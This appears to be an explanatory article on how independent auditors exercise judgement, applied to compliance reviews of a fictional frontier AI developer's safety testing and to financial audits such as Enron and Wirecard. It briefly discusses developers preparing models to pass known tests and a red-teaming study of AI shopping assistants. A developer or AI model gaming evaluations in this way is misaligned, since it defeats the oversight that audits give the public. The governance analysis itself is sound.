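# How independent auditors exercise judgement when assessing AI systems

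## What auditors decide for themselves

An audit is an examination of an organisation, or of something it has made, by an outside person or body. The independent auditor gathers evidence, compares what the organisation (the auditee) has done with stated criteria, and reports a conclusion that other people can rely on. The best-known audits are of company accounts, but banks, airlines and nuclear plants also undergo similar outside checks. More recently, lawmakers have begun to require audits of some AI systems. A few developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI of the day) have agreed to let outsiders check whether they keep their own safety promises.

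Criteria never cover everything an auditor meets, so auditors fill the gaps with professional judgement. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance work on anything other than past accounts, defines professional judgement as applying training, knowledge and experience to make informed decisions about what to do in the circumstances. Auditors have discretion in these decisions where the rules permit more than one answer.

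Developers usually put their safety promises in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a dangerous threshold. Twelve companies had such a policy in May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Two of them, Anthropic and G42, had by then committed to paying an outsider to check that they follow it.

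An invented example shows what such an outsider faces. A developer called Larkfield has promised in its framework to carry out "adequate testing" before it releases any new model. The testing must cover two dangers, help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks, and must finish at least fourteen days before release. Larkfield releases a model in June and hires an independent auditor to report whether it kept the promise. The auditor learns that:

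- testers finished the cyberattack tests twenty days before release and the biology tests twelve days before;
- nine days before release, engineers trained the model further to improve its programming, and nobody repeated the cyberattack tests;
- the logs of one of the six cyberattack test runs are missing, and the head of testing says that the run went well;
- Larkfield's own staff had used the model for three months before release, a practice on which the framework is silent.

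A calendar settles the fourteen days. Nothing so simple settles "adequate".

### Audits, evaluations and red-teaming

People in AI use "audit", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Verifying means confirming whether a specific claim is true. Evaluating means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit can include both, but it is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines records, technology and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the auditee meets a standard. A testing firm that reports that Larkfield's model solved 31 of 100 hacking exercises has done an evaluation. The result becomes part of an audit when someone independent compares it with what Larkfield promised and concludes whether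 Larkfield kept its promise.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, notes that some people use the term for an open-ended search for unforeseen risks, and others for a test of one particular line of attack. Either exercise can end in a list of problems, but an audit has to end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, because its readers need to act on it. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, use this requirement to distinguish an audit from a risk assessment.

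In aerospace, an audit of how the parts of a system work together needs an external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and, if a fault could lie in the system as a whole, evidence from tests of the whole system. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for AI audits of this kind, kept 58, and found large gaps between those 58 and the aerospace expectations. Nearly two-thirds proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. The sample excludes audits that look at a model alone, so it does not represent the whole field.

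Homewood and colleagues call work like the Larkfield engagement a compliance review rather than an audit, because the auditee imposed the standard on itself and because audits tend to be more formal and provide more assurance. The wider sense of "audit" still fits if there are stated criteria, a reported conclusion and an independent auditor. The auditor's independence is less certain here because Larkfield pays for the work. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes audits by the developer's own contractors as "second-party" audits, one level below third-party audits. Lam and colleagues accept an auditor paid by the auditee, but only with rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

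### Criteria, materiality, scepticism and assurance

Criteria are the benchmarks against which an auditor judges the auditee. The IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Larkfield's promise is clearly relevant, but it may not be complete, because it doesn't cover training after the tests, or neutral, because Larkfield wrote it. *ISSAI 100* (2025), which sets out basic principles for public-sector auditors, adds that an auditor should be able to measure the subject consistently against the criteria. Two competent auditors could interpret "adequate" differently, so the promise is also a poor basis for consistent measurement.

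A fault is material if knowing about it would probably influence the decisions of the report's intended readers. Under *ISSAI 100*, the auditor judges this by interpreting what those readers need. Financial auditors often express the size of a fault as a sum of money, but even a small fault can be material because of its nature or context.

Professional scepticism is an attitude that combines a questioning mind, alertness to signs that something is wrong, and a critical eye for evidence. The IAASB lets auditors treat documents as genuine unless they have a reason not to, and doesn't expect them to disregard a person's past honesty, but believing that someone is honest never excuses them from checking. Larkfield's auditor need not suspect the head of testing of lying about the missing run, but must look for evidence beyond the head of testing's word.

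Assurance is the confidence that an audit gives its readers, and it comes in two levels. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states the conclusion positively, as in "In our opinion, Larkfield complied in all material respects." Limited assurance rests on less work, and the conclusion is stated negatively, as in "Nothing has come to our attention to make us believe that Larkfield did not comply." A reader in a hurry may miss the difference. The materiality threshold is the same for both because the readers' needs are the same, but limited assurance carries a greater risk that the auditor has missed a material fault. The IAASB does not allow an auditor to relabel a job as limited assurance because there is too little evidence for reasonable assurance. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues have proposed a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

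### Five decisions

Several published schemes classify audits or the choices within them. The IAASB names four matters that particularly require professional judgement: materiality and the risk of a wrong conclusion; the nature, timing and extent of the work; whether the evidence is enough; and what to conclude from it. Homewood and colleagues organise a compliance review around six questions, including who conducts it, what information the reviewer sees and what the public learns. Whoever commissions the review makes many of those choices. Bogen places assessments on a scale from exploratory, through structured and focused, to specific, and also classifies them by how independent the assessor is. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) has a simpler division into two types. In a "Bobby" audit, the auditor checks a well-defined property, as a constable on the beat checks for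 badly parked cars. In a "Sherlock" audit, the auditor investigates something loosely defined and has to infer the general picture from the examples found.

The grouping below starts from the IAASB's list, adds scope, the meaning of the criteria, and disclosure, and sorts all the items by the decision the auditor makes. It does not come from any of these works, and no standard recognises it.

**Scope** is what the auditor examines. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at a company as a whole, because a model used only inside the company can cause harm and because a sound verdict on one component can mislead people about the rest. By that reasoning, the audit should cover Larkfield's three months of internal use. Larkfield can reply that it hired the auditor to check a promise, and that the promise didn't cover internal use. The two sides normally agree on scope in the engagement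 letter before work begins, so it is partly negotiated. But IAASB's standard forbids taking the job as an assurance engagement if the client's limits would prevent the auditor from reaching any conclusion, unless the law requires it.

Auditors must next decide **what the criteria mean**. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which covers whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which covers whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. Larkfield's use of "adequate" combines the two, because an auditor can't judge whether it complied without judging whether its testing was good enough. Real frameworks pose similar problems. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input", which no conduct could breach, and OpenAI's description of its early risk thresholds as "speculative".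 In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer scored 25% for its commitment to share test results, partly because it had written that it would "plan to continue" sharing them. The score therefore depended in part on how a grader interpreted that phrase.

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to handle a vague commitment:

- The auditor can grade it as it stands, which is cheap and easy to follow but leaves the result wide open to interpretation.
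- Someone can translate it into controls, concrete measures that an assessor can tick off as present or absent. For Larkfield one control might be "repeat the cyberattack tests after any further training".
- Someone can describe levels of maturity for each process, from improvised to fully managed, and set the level that the company must reach.

The second and third methods make the auditor's work more uniform, but they also shift the judgement to whoever writes the controls or levels, which in this scheme is the developer or a firm working for it. Larkfield might well have left out the control about further training.

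**Auditors choose which evidence to gather and decide when they have enough.** The IAASB distinguishes the quantity of evidence (sufficiency) from its quality (appropriateness). Homewood and colleagues sort sources of evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports, show how it puts that into practice. Operational sources, such as staff interviews and walkthroughs, show what people do from day to day. Technical sources include the test results and the model itself. Each further tier supports firmer findings but costs more and increases the risk of a leak.

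The auditor also chooses between testing the model directly and checking Larkfield's tests. Lam and colleagues prefer checking because, they argue, auditors who run the tests themselves lose the distance they need to judge how rigorous the tests were. They concede that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping. Larkfield's auditor has a further reason to test directly, because Larkfield's records describe the model before its last round of training and so cannot show what that training did.

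*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) reviews the financial auditing standards and reports that management's answers to an auditor's questions are never sufficient evidence on their own, and neither is a written statement from management. Other evidence has to corroborate them. The head of testing's word therefore cannot replace the missing log, but the rule doesn't settle whether the five surviving logs are sufficient without it.

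Auditors use materiality to judge **the seriousness of a fault**. Larkfield clearly broke a rule by finishing its biology tests two days late. But if the results were reassuring and its managers had read them well before release, few readers would change any decision on learning of the delay. The extra training in programming broke no explicit rule, but it meant that nobody had tested the released model for the danger that such training seems most likely to increase. Most readers would want to know that. An auditor who ranked faults by how plainly they broke the written rules would wrongly treat the late tests as the more serious fault.

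Auditors decide **the conclusion and its disclosure** last. Besides a clean conclusion, the auditor can give a qualified one (Larkfield complied, except in a stated respect), an adverse one (it did not comply), or a disclaimer (the evidence does not allow a conclusion). Under the IAASB's standard, the choice depends on how material the problem is and how pervasive, meaning how much of the subject matter it affects. An auditor who discovers halfway through that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing and, if the work continues, cannot give a clean conclusion. Larkfield's auditor could defend a qualified conclusion that names the extra training, or an adverse one if the auditor takes "adequate" to mean at least that somebody tested the model customers received.

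Someone other than the auditor may decide what the public reads. Homewood and colleagues treat this as the company's choice, with options ranging from publishing nothing, to stating only that a review took place, to publishing a detailed report. Lam and colleagues would instead require the auditor to publish the result for each criterion. Brundage and colleagues accept summaries or redacted versions for the public, with the full report going to the board and sometimes to regulators.

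### How much room the rules leave

In each of the five decisions, the auditor's latitude depends on whether there is a fixed rule, a vague rule that needs interpreting, or no rule. The table shows each decision in all three situations, using Larkfield's case throughout.

| Decision | Applying a fixed rule | Interpreting a vague rule | Deciding without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The framework names two dangers, so the auditor examines the tests for both | Whether the model counts as "new" again after the extra training | Whether to look into internal use |
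| Meaning of the criteria | "At least fourteen days" | "Adequate testing" | What a developer owes its users when it changes a model after testing |
| Evidence | The head of testing's word is not enough | Whether five logs out of six are "sufficient" | How to test for a cyberattack skill that nobody has yet measured |
| Seriousness | Twelve days is a breach of a fourteen-day rule | Whether the breach would influence readers' decisions | How to weigh a gap in biology testing against one in cyberattack testing |
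| Conclusion and disclosure | A limited-assurance conclusion takes the negative form | Whether the doubts are "pervasive" | Whether to raise internal use in the public summary |

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between weak and strong discretion explains why the middle column differs in kind from the right-hand one. He was writing about judges, in a dispute with H. L. A. Hart that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dworkin on Hart's Model of Rules* summarises. Dworkin argued that people have weak discretion when a standard binds them but they cannot apply it mechanically. A sergeant ordered to pick his most experienced soldiers has to judge who they are, and can get it wrong. People have strong discretion when the authority that gave them the choice has set no standard for it, as when the sergeant is ordered simply to pick five men. Dworkin also recognised a second weak sense of discretion,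 in which nobody can overturn the decision, as with an umpire's call.

Larkfield's auditor has weak discretion over "adequate" and something close to strong discretion over whether to write about internal use. Outsiders can still criticise a choice made with strong discretion as foolish or unfair by their own standards. Finality is separate from both kinds of discretion, so an auditor whom no one can overrule can still misread "adequate".

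Hart argued that a vague rule such as "no vehicles in the park" has a core of settled meaning, which surely covers cars, and a penumbra of cases that the rule does not decide. In his view, a judge who rules on a penumbral case is making law. Dworkin answered that the law contains principles as well as rules, and that these principles still bind the judge when the rules do not decide a case.

The difference matters to Larkfield if the auditor concludes that adequate testing required repeating the cyberattack tests. On Hart's account, the auditor has made a new rule and applied it to something already done, which is unfair to Larkfield unless the auditor announced the rule in advance. On Dworkin's account, the framework's purpose of keeping risk at an acceptable level required the repeat all along, and Larkfield should have seen that.

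Professional standards are closer to Dworkin's account. The IAASB holds that others can evaluate a judgement by whether it applied the principles competently and fitted the facts known at the date of the report. It also bars auditors from citing judgement to justify a decision that the facts and evidence do not support. Both rules make sense only if judgements can be mistaken. Hart's account fits better where auditors choose both the subject and the criteria, as public-sector auditors do in what *ISSAI 100* calls direct reporting. Even then, they have to consider risk and materiality.

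Auditors' judgements can also be divided into judgements of fact and judgements of value. Whether five test runs could have missed a serious hacking skill is a question of fact, and so is whether the extra training strengthened that skill. Even if nobody knows the answers, more evidence would reduce the doubt. How large a chance of missing such a skill is tolerable is a question of value, which more testing cannot settle. Calling the testing "adequate" involves both kinds of judgement, so an auditor who reports only that conclusion gives readers no way to tell whether they disagree with the auditor about the model or about acceptable risk.

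Lam and colleagues accept that auditors make both kinds of judgement. One of their examples is deciding whether the auditee's ethical justification for an important choice is reasonable. They want auditors of such matters to have expertise in ethics or sociology, just as technical audits need technical expertise. Assessing materiality also involves a judgement of value. Auditors predict what would influence their readers instead of relying on their own view of what matters, but they must still choose which readers to consider. A hospital that runs Larkfield's model, an investor in the company and a member of the public who has never heard of it would set different thresholds for what is material.

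### The case for discretion and the case against it

The main argument for giving auditors discretion is that nobody can write rules for dangers that nobody has foreseen. Bogen defends exploratory work for this reason, as a broad search for problems that no checklist contains. Larkfield's framework is a small example of such a gap, since its drafters did not consider that a model might be trained further after the tests.

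Fixed rules can also be gamed, because a developer that knows exactly which tests an auditor will run can prepare a model to pass them without reducing the underlying danger. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors, within a standardised process, to choose their methods, adjust the scope as issues emerge and set their own measures, rather than only validate the company's, as a weaker auditor would. In financial auditing, IAASB similarly warns that discussing detailed procedures with the auditee can make those procedures too predictable. Its standard lets auditors depart from a required procedure in exceptional circumstances, if that procedure would not achieve its aim and they use another that does.

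Judgement can also make audits inconsistent. Two auditors with the same Larkfield file could honestly reach opposite conclusions, one clean and one adverse. Anyone comparing Larkfield with a rival could then mistake a difference between the auditors for a difference between Larkfield and its rival. Lam and colleagues see this risk across AI auditing, where most laws that call for audits give little guidance on how to perform them. Auditors can be biased without realising it. The word "adequate" leaves room for an auditor who has spent a career building tests to trust test scores too much, and for one who came from law to trust documents too much.

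Auditors also face commercial pressure. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors want to keep large clients, that small firms may feel this pressure most, and that a firm selling the same client other services has a further reason to be lenient. They also note that auditors' interest in their own reputation pushes the other way. Vague criteria make the pressure more dangerous, because a lenient reading of "adequate" is never plainly false. The standards offer some protection. As *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* explains, a client's disagreement without new evidence is only the opinion of the party under audit and should carry no weight in either direction. A comment from the partner who supervises the audit is legitimate input, although it is not evidence either. This approach works well for questions of fact, but it helps less when Larkfield objects that the auditor is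 too cautious about risk, because no new evidence could settle that disagreement.

People who favour strict criteria and people who favour looser ones both warn of box-ticking, with reason. A company can meet the letter of every item on a rigid list without serving its purpose, and an auditor can tick off a vague commitment almost regardless of what the company does.

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) questions whether companies and audit firms can use discretion well. When a public body commissions a one-off audit of its own system, a court can later examine whether the audit was appropriate, and legal tests of reasonableness allow flexible approaches. Companies, compliance departments and audit firms work differently, and audits that recur across an industry become standardised. If that is right, Larkfield's first auditor may think carefully about what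 "adequate" means, but by the fifth audit, the auditor may reuse the previous year's answer.

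## Financial audits: how judgement is guided and inspected

Auditors of company accounts work under unusually detailed rules, and regulators publish figures on how often auditors fail to meet them. Most countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes and national regulators adapt. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that perform them. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed.

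Both sets of standards require auditors to exercise judgement. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, on auditors' general responsibilities, an auditor "must" do so. *ISA (Ireland) 200 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the version of the IAASB's general standard issued by the Irish audit regulator, IAASA, also requires auditors to evaluate the judgements that managers made in preparing the accounts, a decision that is not among the four the IAASB singles out for other assurance work. Profit depends on many of these managers' judgements, including how many customers will fail to pay and how long a machine will last.

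The example of an invented company, Castell, shows where these decisions arise. Castell makes industrial pumps and reports a pre-tax profit of $200 million for the year to December.

### How large an error matters

Castell's auditor starts by setting a materiality threshold. A common rule of thumb is 5% of profit before tax, which gives $10 million on Castell's profit of $200 million. The auditor still has to choose which profit figure to use. If Castell spent $100 million closing a factory this year, the auditor could add that back to profit, arguing that investors look past one-off costs. The threshold would then be 5% of $300 million, or $15 million.

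Arthur Andersen made a choice of this kind at Enron, where it found errors but misjudged how serious they were. In its audit of the 1997 accounts, Andersen proposed corrections that would have cut profit by $51 million. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen signed the accounts anyway. Enron reported a net profit of $105 million that year, so the errors came to almost half of it. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress in 2001 that the team had compared the errors with "normalised" earnings, which left out large one-off charges, and that they came to less than 8% of that figure.

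The percentage is only a starting point. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned in 1999 that a much smaller error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

Several errors, each below $10 million, can add up to more than that, so the auditor sets lower limits for individual parts of the accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on sampling, uses the term "tolerable misstatement" for such a limit. Suppose customers owe Castell $150 million (its receivables) and the auditor sets the limit for receivables at $7.5 million.

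### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially wrong. In the PCAOB's *AS 1101* it has these components:

- inherent risk, the chance of a material error before anyone considers the company's own checks;
- control risk, the chance that those checks fail to prevent the error or catch it in time;
- detection risk, the chance that the auditor's work misses it too.

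Inherent risk and control risk belong to the company, and the auditor can only estimate them. The auditor can change detection risk, by doing more work or less. Some auditors put numbers on all of them and multiply:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose Castell's auditor will accept an audit risk of 0.05 on receivables. The auditor sets inherent risk at 0.8, because sales staff earn bonuses on December orders, and control risk at 0.5, because the auditor believes Castell's checks would catch about half of all material errors. The allowable detection risk is then 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, so the audit tests may have up to a one-in-eight chance of missing a material error. If the auditor instead believes the checks would catch three-quarters of such errors, control risk is 0.25 and the allowable detection risk doubles to 0.25.

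In a simple form of sampling, the auditor picks individual dollars at random from the $150 million and checks the invoice behind each one. If $7.5 million of the balance (5%) is fictitious, the chance that a sample of *n* dollars contains no fictitious ones is 0.95 to the power *n*. The auditor needs 41 dollars to bring that chance down to 0.125 but only 28 to bring it down to 0.25, so greater trust in Castell's controls has cut the sample by about a third.

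If the trust was misplaced and control risk was actually 0.5, audit risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10, twice what the auditor meant to accept. PCAOB inspectors described a mistake of this sort in *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026). Deloitte relied on controls when it decided how much of a consumer staples company's revenue to test, but in some business units it had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record revenue. As a result, its sample for one unit was too small.

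AS 2315 contains a longer version of the formula that splits detection risk between analytical procedures (such as comparing this year's sales with last year's) and tests of individual items. With a target of 0.05 and inherent risk at its maximum of 1, an auditor who does not rely on controls or analytical procedures can accept only a 5% risk of error in the tests of items. An auditor who puts control risk at 0.5 and the risk from analytical procedures at 0.3 can accept a 33% risk. If both are 0.1, the auditor may not need to test individual items at all.

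The formula applies exact arithmetic to estimated inputs. IAASA describes risk assessment as "a matter of professional judgment, rather than a matter capable of precise measurement", and does not require auditors to use the formula. The formula's main use is to make auditors state how much they rely on the client's controls to justify less testing.

It also can't help an auditor who misunderstands the client's business. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. In 2024, the SEC alleged that one of FTX's auditors, Prager Metis, had not properly considered whether it had the competence and resources for the job. It also alleged that the firm had failed to understand the risk from FTX's relationship with Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder controlled. Prager Metis settled without admitting or denying the findings. If the SEC was right, the firm failed before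 it did any testing, when it took the client and assessed its risks without enough knowledge.

### Evidence and estimates

Even a large sample can miss errors if it is drawn from the wrong records. An auditor who samples only the bills that Castell has recorded will not find any that it left out. AS 2315 suggests looking for those in payments made after the year end. An auditor who examines every document can still fail to recognise the false ones.

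When paperwork is missing, the auditor also has to judge whether the conclusion would still hold if the undocumented item were wrong. When testing controls, the auditor should ordinarily count such an item as a failure if no alternative check is possible. Under that rule, the auditor of Larkfield, the AI developer in the earlier example, would treat the cyberattack test run that has no logs as not properly carried out, unless other evidence showed that it was.

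Auditors cannot check an estimate against an invoice. Castell, for example, has set aside $30 million for warranty repairs on pumps it has already sold, and nobody yet knows what those repairs will cost. The IAASB's flowchart for its standard on estimates, *ISA 540 Flowchart Three Testing Approaches*, shows three ways to test an estimate. The auditor can look at events up to the date of the audit report, such as claims that have since come in; test the method, assumptions and data that managers used; or make a separate estimate, as a single figure or a range.

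Suppose Castell's auditor makes a separate estimate of $34 million to $46 million, which puts the company's figure $4 million to $16 million too low. The auditor has also found $3 million of profit on pumps that Castell recorded as sold in December but did not ship until January. Together these errors overstate profit by $7 million to $19 million, against a threshold of $10 million. Auditors conventionally measure from the nearer end of their range, which gives $7 million, so the accounts pass. If the range had started at $38 million, the total would have been $11 million and the accounts would have failed. The width of the range therefore matters as much as its midpoint, and a less certain auditor will tend to find a smaller error.

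Both of Castell's errors increase profit. Under the IAASB's *ISA 540 (Revised)*, the auditor must evaluate whether there are signs of management bias and, if so, what they mean for the rest of the audit.

Auditors also have to decide how far to trust the people who supply the evidence. The PCAOB tells them not to assume that managers are either honest or dishonest.

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. EY had given its accounts clean opinions for years. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that, for three years, EY had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money to confirm the balances, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. This was a failure to judge the quality of evidence. IAASA's standard includes a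 closely matching warning about relying on a single document of a kind open to fraud as the only support for a material amount.

### Four forms of opinion

Auditors of accounts also call a clean opinion "unqualified". The table shows when each of the other forms applies.

| | The accounts contain a material error | The auditor could not get enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The problem affects a limited part of the accounts | Qualified opinion | Qualified opinion |
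| The problem is pervasive | Adverse opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

If Castell raises its warranty provision and moves the January sales, it gets a clean opinion. If the auditor puts the total error at $11 million and Castell refuses to correct it, the auditor will probably give a qualified opinion that names the provision and the sales. If a fire had destroyed most of Castell's records, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion or, under the PCAOB's standards, could withdraw from the job.

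The SEC doesn't normally accept accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion from companies listed in the United States. If Castell were listed there, it would have a strong reason to make the correction. Its auditor would also know that refusing a clean opinion over $1 million could keep the company from filing valid accounts.

A clean opinion does not show how close the decision was. To give readers more information, the PCAOB requires auditors of most listed companies to describe "critical audit matters", which are material matters that involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. Castell's warranty provision would be an obvious candidate.

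### Would another auditor agree?

Researchers have tested this by giving many auditors the same file. In *An Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgements* (1974), Robert Ashton asked 63 auditors to rate the strength of a company's payroll controls in 32 invented cases. The average correlation between two auditors' ratings was 0.70, where 1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. When the same auditors rated the cases again weeks later, their new ratings correlated with their old ones at 0.81 on average. Some of the disagreement between auditors therefore came from each auditor's inconsistency.

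Auditors agreed much less when they had to plan work based on the controls. Edward Joyce, in *Expert Judgment in Audit Program Planning* (1976), gave 35 auditors descriptions of a company's controls over receivables and asked how many hours of each kind of work they would plan. The average correlation between their answers was about 0.37. Auditors may broadly agree on which companies have higher control risk and still plan very different amounts of testing.

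These experiments are small and half a century old, and they predate both PCAOB inspections and the sampling standard, which took effect in 1983. Correlation can also overstate how much auditors agree. Two auditors who rank every case identically have a perfect correlation even if one is consistently stricter, and that difference could decide whether a company passes.

Client relationships can bias auditors' judgement in the client's favour. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 auditors from one of the largest US firms judged the same five ambiguous cases. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and the rest imagined that a different company doing business with it had. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the audited company's accounts followed the rules.

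Nobody in that experiment stood to earn a fee, so the imagined relationship alone made the difference. In another experiment they describe, people playing a buyer's or seller's auditor privately estimated a company's value and were paid for accuracy. Their estimates still leaned towards their client's interest, which suggests that they believed their own estimates. Penalties for deliberate dishonesty would do little about a bias that auditors can't see in themselves. Real relationships are also stronger than imagined ones. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

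In company auditing, the client chooses its auditor, and other people check the auditor's judgements. Assigning auditors at random would remove the client's power to choose.

### Records, second partners and inspectors

The checks depend on auditors recording their reasons. Under IAASA's standard, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to understand from the file the significant judgements behind the conclusions. Castell's auditor would have to record what they tested and why the results justified a control risk of 0.25, not just that the controls "looked good".

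Before the firm issues its report, a second partner, or someone of similar standing from outside the audit team, reviews the significant judgements. Under the PCAOB's rules, the firm may not release the report until this reviewer approves. The reviewer has no personal relationship with Castell to protect but usually works for the same firm, which wants to keep the client.

External inspectors from the PCAOB visit firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and other firms at least once every three years. In the 2025 inspection of Deloitte, they reviewed parts of 64 audits, of which 48 were chosen for their risks, 12 at random, and four by a team working on particular topics. Three of the 64, all chosen for risk, had a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that Deloitte had signed its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence.

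Such a finding means that inspectors thought the auditor lacked good enough grounds for its opinion, not that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they normally see the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures but can't question the company's managers or examine its books. None of Deloitte's three deficient audits led to a correction of the accounts or a withdrawn opinion.

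Inspection results have improved for the Big Four, the firms that audit companies worth about 80% of the US stock market. Their combined deficiency rate was 26% in both 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* gives 2025 rates of 5% each for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The next two largest firms, Grant Thornton and BDO, had rates of 33% and 34%.

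CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that a more lenient regulator may explain part of the fall from 20% to 8%. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The article calculates the odds that chance alone produced the fall at 1 in 14,000. The reports' dates were also unusual, running from May 21 to July 22, whereas the board had dated all four firms' reports on the same day the year before. Firms can privately challenge draft findings before the board and then seek SEC review, so a challenge could explain the delay.

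The post acknowledges that this is speculative. The odds it gives rule out luck, but they don't show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient, or different audits were chosen for inspection. The PCAOB cautions that its results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms, because the mix of audits changes. Outsiders can't determine which explanation is right because the law keeps draft findings and firms' challenges to them confidential. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls also stay confidential if the firm addresses them within 12 months.

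Other inspection results are worse. The PCAOB found problems in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, and in about half of those at eight mid-sized firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports problems in 66% of brokerage firm audits in 2025, down from more than 75% in 2024. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a survey of audit regulators covering 52 jurisdictions. The survey showed a long-term decline in findings since 2014, but an increase since 2022 in listed-company audits with at least one finding.

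### AI tools in audit work

Audit firms now use AI to summarise board minutes, sort contracts and match documents to samples. *Auditor judgment in the fourth industrial revolution*, by Samiolo, Spence and Toh, draws on interviews with 44 auditors, regulators and suppliers of AI software. It finds that this supposedly simple work involves a good deal of deliberation. Junior auditors also learn their craft by doing it. A trainee who matches hundreds of invoices may learn to notice when one looks wrong, and a firm that automates the task could lose that training. The interviews identify this risk but can't measure how much skill auditors have lost.

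In March 2026 the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issued guidance on generative AI, which produces content, and agentic AI, which carries out several steps towards a goal. The FRC's announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) distinguishes three dangers: a tool's output may be deficient, an auditor may misuse a sound output, or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even if everyone follows it. In one example, a tool finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts, and the auditor mistakes this for a summary of the contracts as a whole and misses other obligations. In another, a tool rates a company's controls one by one and overlooks a weakness that several of them share, so an auditor who relied on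 the rating could set control risk too low and test too little.

The FRC sets no minimum accuracy. Auditors use professional judgement to decide how much confidence they need in an output, depending on how they will use it. A firm may accept a higher risk of faulty output if the new procedure reduces audit risk more than the alternatives would. For instance, a tool might examine all of Castell's invoices instead of 41 dollars' worth, but provide weaker evidence about each. The FRC accepts in its guidance that it may be impossible to compare the two numerically.

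Firms would find these judgements easier if they tracked how their tools perform. An earlier FRC review of six large firms found that none monitored how automated tools affected audit quality, Board Agenda reported in March 2026. Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, said people remain accountable for audit quality. A week earlier, the FRC had announced it would do fewer inspections and rely more on firms' own quality systems.

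Reviewing an AI tool's work is harder than it sounds. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for failures in AI shopping assistants, once with help from AI agents and once without. The agents suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports, but the participants made the final decisions. With help, the participants' average rate of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of attacks. They also often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change.

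The participants were probing chatbots rather than examining accounts, and accepting an assessment is not a mistake if the assessment is right. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a human signature alone shows that a human made the judgement. A second partner who reads a fluent AI draft could have the same difficulty.

### Where the comparison with AI audits breaks down

Brundage and colleagues want an inspectorate for AI auditors modelled on the PCAOB. In financial auditing, accounting rules define what Castell may count as a sale, so its auditor doesn't have to invent a definition of profit. Frontier AI has few settled standards, so the inspectors would have less to check auditors' work against. Developers can also strongly influence when an outside assessment takes place, what it covers and what the public learns.

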